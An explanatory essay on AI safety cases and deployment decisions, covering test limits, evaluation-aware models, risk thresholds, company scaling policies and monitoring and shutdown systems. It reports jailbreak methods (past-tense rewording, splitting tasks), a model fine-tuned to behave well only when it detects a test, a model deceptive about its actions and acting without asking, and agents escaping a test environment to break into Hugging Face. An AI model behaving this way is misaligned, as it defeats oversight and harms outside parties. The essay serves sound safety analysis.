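1. Many tests do not measure what they are supposed to measure. A model may find a shortcut to the right answer in a multiple-choice test, or do worse in a test than it does elsewhere.
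2. Good test results do not reliably predict behaviour with real users.
3. Testers cannot anticipate every way in which a system might fail.

When researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. A developer who compared the versions only on those benchmarks would have wrongly concluded that the new one was no worse, and could then have used the calculations above to carry over the old version's safety record.

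In a safety case, each of the three reasons is a separate defeater for the step from "the model passed the tests" to "the model is safe in use". Running more tests of the same kind does not resolve any of them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances, like those in some older safety-critical industries, that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

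### Inputs that an attacker chooses

The estimates so far assume that inputs arrive by chance. But an attacker looks for an input that makes the system fail and can then use it every time. The script that deletes the backups only on 29 February fails on 1 day in 1,461, but someone who can change the computer's clock can make it fail on any day.

An attacker can send inputs from only one class, which raises that class's share in Bishop and Povyakalo's formula to 100%. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is acceptable even then, testers need about 3/q tests without a failure in every class, where q is the highest acceptable failure probability. With 1,000 classes and a q of 1 in 10,000, that is 30 million tests instead of 30,000. Even those tests would bound only the average failure probability in each class, and an attacker can pick the worst input in the class.

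Bengio and colleagues report that simply rewording a harmful request in the past tense can get it past a language model's safety training. Attackers also split harmful tasks into steps that look harmless, which defeats any check that examines one request at a time. As of February 2026, the success rate of such attacks was falling but still fairly high.

In red-teaming, testers imitate attackers by searching for failures instead of sampling inputs at random. If skilled people search and find no failures, that is much better evidence than passing the same number of random tests. This evidence supports a claim about attackers with similar skill, time and tools. The claim becomes weaker as attackers get better tools, even if the system stays the same.

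A proof has an advantage here because it covers every input in the model, including any an attacker finds. If the company has proved that its checker never approves a script containing the deletion command, no attacker can get such a script approved. The attacker has to look outside the model, perhaps for another command that destroys backups. This is a good reason to limit what the agent's scripts are allowed to do, so that fewer such routes exist.

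### Systems that can recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies whether tests can then tell an aligned model, which follows its developers' intentions everywhere, from one that does so only when it detects a test. The main theorem has three assumptions:

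- The testers see the model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- A model's behaviour can depend on clues about whether it is in a test.
- There are two possible models that behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently elsewhere.

According to the theorem, no test of this kind can tell those two models apart. The proof is that both models choose each action with the same probability at every point in the tests, so any set of results is as likely from one model as from the other. Any method of deciding between them based on the results is therefore no better than a guess.

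Assuming that two such models exist already assumes most of the conclusion. The assumption can also hold for simple programs that have no information about tests. For example, the 29 February script behaves exactly like a harmless one in March. The more important question is how easily an AI system could come to behave this way.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid without stepping in lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge over the lava, but in real use only half the layouts have them. One possible agent always avoids lava. A second uses the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. A third takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. All three pass every test, and testing more layouts with guardrails would not distinguish them. Test layouts without guardrails would expose the two unsafe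 agents, but another agent might rely on a clue that the testers had not noticed.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when an equivalent prompt lacked the signal. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, but it doesn't measure how often one arises unintentionally.

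Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests are still useful despite the theorem, because they can reveal violations and rule out models that misbehave under test conditions. One of the two remaining models may also be more likely than the other, but the evidence for that has to come from something other than the tests, such as how the developers trained the model or what researchers find inside it. Researchers have not yet established which internal features would show that a model is reliably aligned.

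Another option is to make tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro proves that

> V ≤ √(2I)

where V is the largest possible difference between the probability of any behaviour in tests and its probability in real use. I is the amount of information, in natural-logarithm units, that the model's inputs give about which of the two it is in. If the inputs give no such information, the model has to behave the same way in both.

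A related limit, which is easier to interpret, depends on how accurately a detector can tell test inputs from real ones. If the best possible detector is right about a fraction a of an equal mix of the two, the difference V is at most 2a − 1. For example, if the detector is right 51% of the time, V is at most 2 percentage points.

That may be good enough for common mistakes, but a model that never deletes a backup in tests could still delete one in up to 2% of real tasks. Lowering that maximum to 1 in 10,000 requires that even the best possible detector be right no more than 50.005% of the time. A developer who tries to build a detector and fails has not shown that the limit is met, because the model may respond to clues that the developer's detector misses.

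## Deciding whether to deploy

Even when a safety property is unproven, the decision to use a system depends on how likely the system is to do harm, how bad the harm would be, and what people would gain from using it.

### The deployment threshold

Let B be the benefit of using a system if it does not violate the safety property during the planned use, L the net loss if it does, and p the probability that it does. Not using the system counts as zero. On average, using it is worthwhile if

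> (1 − p)B − pL > 0, which is the same as p < B/(B + L)

If the loss is as large as the benefit, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

The chance that the property is false is an upper limit on p, because a system can lack the property and still get through the planned use without violating it. For example, the 29 February script will not fail if a company runs it only in March. Estimates based on failure-free operation can also provide an upper limit on p. In the earlier example, a system with a 90% prior chance of perfection and 1,000 clean uses had at most a 2.6% chance of failing in the next 1,000. That limit is low enough to justify deployment only if the loss is less than about 37 times the benefit.

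Reducing the loss is often easier than reducing the probability. If L falls from 1,000 times B to 10 times B, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 9%. The company might do this in an afternoon by making a second set of backups that the agent cannot reach. Getting the same improvement from testing would take about 90 times as many failure-free uses.

The threshold applies to all hazards together. Suppose a system has ten separate hazards, each with a 0.05% chance of causing a loss 1,000 times the benefit. Each hazard passes on its own, but their total of about 0.5% is five times the 0.1% limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI companies mostly decide whether to accept each risk separately, and often do not say how they would judge the total.

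### When the probability is only known within a range

Suppose the agent would save the company $10,000 over the next ten months, and losing the backups would cost $1 million. The threshold is then just under 1%. The engineers can only justify saying that p is between 0.1% and 5%, so the formula supports using the agent if p is 0.1% and rejecting it if p is 5%.

Under an expected-value rule, the decision-maker replaces the range with a single probability and chooses the option with the best average result. Under a worst-case rule, the decision-maker calculates each option's average result for every probability in the range and chooses the option whose lowest average is highest. The table shows the results of both rules for three options. In the restricted trial, the agent does a few tasks on a separate machine, which would save $2,000 and could cost $10,000.

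| Probability of a violation | Full use | Restricted trial | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, the low end | $8,990 | $1,988 | $0 |
| 0.5%, the engineers' best estimate | $4,950 | $1,940 | $0 |
| 2.55%, the middle of the range | −$15,755 | $1,694 | $0 |
| 5%, the high end | −$40,500 | $1,400 | $0 |

Under the worst-case rule, the company chooses the trial. Under the expected-value rule, it chooses full use if it trusts the engineers' best estimate, but the trial if it takes the middle of the range. If more evidence brought the high end of the range below 0.8%, the company would choose full use under both rules.

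A worst-case rule gives a lot of power to whoever sets the high end. If a cautious reviewer raised it from 5% to 20%, the trial's worst result would be a loss of $400, and the rule would reject the trial too. The high end therefore needs evidence, just as a prior does. The company should also count the risk of having employees write the scripts instead.

Passing the threshold for full use may not be enough, because many safety standards also require developers to reduce a tolerable risk as far as is reasonably practicable. At a probability of 0.5%, the expected loss from full use is $5,000. If a second set of backups costs $500 and would limit the damage to $10,000, it would reduce the expected loss to $50, so the company should buy it.

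### Losses that cannot be undone

Expected value works best for someone who can absorb a loss. Suppose a company makes 100 separate deployments, each with a 0.9% chance of a $1 million loss and a benefit of $10,000. Each deployment passes the threshold, but the chance that at least one ends in the loss is about 60%. If that loss would bankrupt the company, it may never collect the benefits of the later deployments. When the loss is a death, using expected value also means balancing it against gains that go to other people.

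Waiting to deploy can be worthwhile even when the system passes the threshold, if the possible loss is irreversible. Suppose the probability of a violation is 0.5%, and one month of testing would show for certain whether the agent will destroy the backups. Deploying it now is worth $4,950 on average. Waiting gives up one of the ten months of savings, but the company then deploys the agent only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 99.5% of $9,000, or $8,955. If the company could restore the backups cheaply, it could learn the same thing by using the agent.

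Real tests are rarely this conclusive, but someone deciding whether to deploy should still compare deploying now with deploying later, as well as with never deploying.

### Dangerous capabilities that companies could not rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic had not shown that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then allowed the company to release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the danger thresholds, or if it had passed one and stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, were in place. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below, so it released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters against dangerous requests and better protection against theft. The chief executive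 and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It classified the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the release of a "High" model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

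In both cases, the company treated the lack of proof as a reason for stronger safeguards, but still released the model. This can be reasonable, because a safeguard that costs C and would prevent a loss L is worth having if the probability of danger, p, is greater than C/L. If the safeguard costs a thousandth of the loss, any probability above 0.1% justifies it. But the decision to release the model then depends on the safeguards working, which is also unproven.

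In August 2026 OpenAI applied similar caution during development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports preliminary evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", a higher level at which OpenAI requires safeguards even before release. OpenAI put its strictest controls on Astra and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

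### What the companies' rules say now

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now describes in general terms the approach OpenAI took with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats the capabilities found in a one-time test as a minimum, because users may get more out of the model with better tools and prompts. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. The default is therefore not to deploy, but OpenAI itself decides what risk is acceptable and whether the model meets that standard.

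Anthropic's rules have moved the other way. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, but a rewrite in February 2026 changed this. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that all leading developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if its competitors do not. The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

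Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide. If the report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. The policy requires the strong argument if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

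The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the new version for abandoning the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. But the old rule required it to pause unless its safeguards were adequate, whereas a pause now depends on the company choosing to make one.

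Comparisons with competitors can also distort the threshold. Suppose the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, but competitors would cause 90% of that loss anyway. If a developer counts only the loss it adds but still counts the full benefit, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%. But competitors would probably provide much of the benefit too, and if they would provide 90% of it, the threshold returns to 0.1%. The developer should therefore adjust both the loss and the benefit. Even then, every developer could find its own contribution to the risk acceptable while the total risk was unacceptable.

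Anthropic has also found it harder to show that its models are below a threshold. In February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore decided to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, grades such claims in words, for example calling severe misalignment that is present everywhere but still undetected "very unlikely". To compare this claim with a threshold of 0.1%, a reader needs to know what range of probabilities "very unlikely" covers.

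### Safety cases and staged reviews at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

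Under these guidelines, several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and each can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run's managers should be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. The veto makes a run harder to approve than to stop, because a single unconvinced reviewer can stop it. The veto works only if reviewers can use it without harming their careers, a risk that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch also faced.

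The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines covered only training. In November, OpenAI described a process for a model's whole life, with safety reviews before it moves from research to use by staff and again before public release. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee both have roles in this process. Reviewing internal use separately is important because staff often use the most capable models long before the public does. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know little about how companies make these internal decisions.

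OpenAI has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without asking the user. This decision was easier than those about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent because OpenAI had evidence of bad behaviour rather than a lack of evidence that the model was safe.

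### Who bears the burden of proof in law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers who follow the code should set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, include a safety margin, and give their reasons for deploying. The margin should allow for later improvements in the model, tests that underestimate its abilities, and safeguards that people might get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer should add safeguards, halt the deployment, or withdraw the model.

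For example, the company with the script-writing agent might estimate a 0.5% chance of losing its backups but think the true figure could be five times as high. With a safety margin for this, it would compare 2.5% with its threshold of just under 1%, and would not give the agent full use of its machines. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies often leave out the safety margin.

Under the code, the developer must justify deployment, but it also makes the initial decision without a regulator's approval. In aviation, by contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, so a manufacturer cannot choose a higher one.

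In the United States, Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a different system. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and outside organisations would test the model. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable.

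The two proposals differ most when a regulator is unsure or short of staff. If release requires approval, the developer must wait until the regulator is satisfied. If the regulator can only block a release, the release goes ahead unless the regulator acts in time. An approval system is therefore more likely to delay safe models, and a blocking system is more likely to let dangerous ones through.

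OpenAI has proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, it wants the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor the models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce this and what role governments would play. Developers would bear the burden of proof in principle, but without an enforcer they could pass a threshold without meeting it.

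### Keeping a decision valid

A decision to deploy is based on evidence about a particular system and its use at the time, and both can change. The company can therefore attach conditions to its approval of the agent, such as these:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Expiry date | Approval ends after 90 days or when the underlying model changes, whichever comes first |
| Observations that void the case | A script damages a backup, a test restore fails, or more than 1% of tasks are of a new kind |
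| Monitoring | The company restores a randomly chosen backup every night and checks its contents |
| Withdrawal | An engineer can cut off the agent's access within five minutes, and practises this every month |

An expiry date is stricter than a regular review because someone has to renew the approval once it expires, whereas a system usually stays in use when a review is late. DeepMind's case about scheming, for example, covered only successor models released within four months.

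OpenAI's governance framework requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company also decides every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It may leave a report unchanged if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, even though attackers or users may have found new ways to use them. A separate rule partly closes this gap by requiring an update, for models under the EU's AI Act, when OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting the risk has been seriously undermined.

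The conditions that void a safety case should be specific enough that two people looking at the same log would agree whether they had occurred. For example, a condition should be "a failed test restore" rather than "a significant increase in risk". People should also choose the conditions before deployment, when they have less reason to explain away a bad result.

Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on the alerts. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI teams that receive a security alert that is likely to be serious must pause the affected activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they must also pause it if they can't tell whether the alert is real. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

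In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI later tested its expanded monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity through it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. A breach in September is better evidence, because engineers who improve a system after an incident can be expected to catch the same incident again. The system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

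OpenAI stops models with a system called Control Room, which checks whether each research job still has permission to run. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and if Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. The 35 seconds begin only once someone or something decides to stop the job, and in the September breach, more than 15 minutes may have passed before anyone looked at the alert.

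How much this delay matters depends on how quickly the agent can do harm. If an agent damages one backup a day, a company that notices after two days and takes another day to withdraw it loses three backups. If the agent can delete them all in ten seconds, even an immediate alert comes too late, and the company needs a lock on the backups instead. With the illustrative figures given earlier, an assessor would have only 22% confidence that a developer could withdraw a dangerous system within a week.

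A system's effects may also remain after it is stopped. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company that uses an AI agent to write code for its robots. They raise three challenges to the claim that the company could take the agent down in time: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's capabilities while the safety case still applies, and code that is already in products the company has sold. To address the third, the company would also need a way to find and replace the agent's code in its customers' robots. A developer who lets people download a model cannot recall the copies.

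Someone also has to understand the safety case well enough to notice when it stops applying. Barrett and colleagues worry about rushed decisions and AI-written documents that nobody really understands. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason with it, predict what would follow from it, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

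### Unknown risks and false assurance

Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as frontier AI. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems, whose hazards they understood fairly well. A safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and current methods do not identify the hazards of AI fully or in detail. Relying on one could therefore create a false sense of safety, especially about rare but severe failures.

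One reply is that other ways of deciding have the same weakness, since neither tests nor an expert's approval covers a hazard that nobody has imagined. A written case at least shows which hazards its authors considered, so outsiders can point out what is missing, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case did. This is a good reason to prefer a safety case to an unexplained judgement, but it does not show that either is enough to justify deployment.

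Developers can also include an allowance for unknown hazards. Suppose the listed hazards have a combined probability of 0.05%, and the developer allows 0.5% for hazards nobody has listed. The total is 0.55%, so even perfect control of every listed hazard could not bring it below a threshold of 0.1%. Developers might base the allowance on how often earlier incidents involved a hazard missing from the safety case. A new kind of system may have no such history, in which case the allowance is little more than a guess.

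The better option is often to limit the loss in ways that do not depend on knowing the hazard. A second set of backups that the agent cannot reach protects the company's data whether the agent deletes the first set, overwrites it or does something nobody has thought of. Starting with a few users or keeping a manual alternative can also limit the loss. These measures have limits too, and there may be no equivalent of a second set of backups for the worst harms people fear from advanced AI. The objection is strongest in those cases, because the allowance for unknown hazards is likely to exceed the extremely low threshold.

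False assurance does the most harm when it leads people to risk larger losses. Suppose the company would have given its agent only the restricted trial, with a 1% chance of losing $10,000. A good safety case halves that probability, so the company allows full use, where the loss would be $1 million. The expected loss rises from $100 to $5,000, even though the safety case was correct and the agent is less likely to fail.
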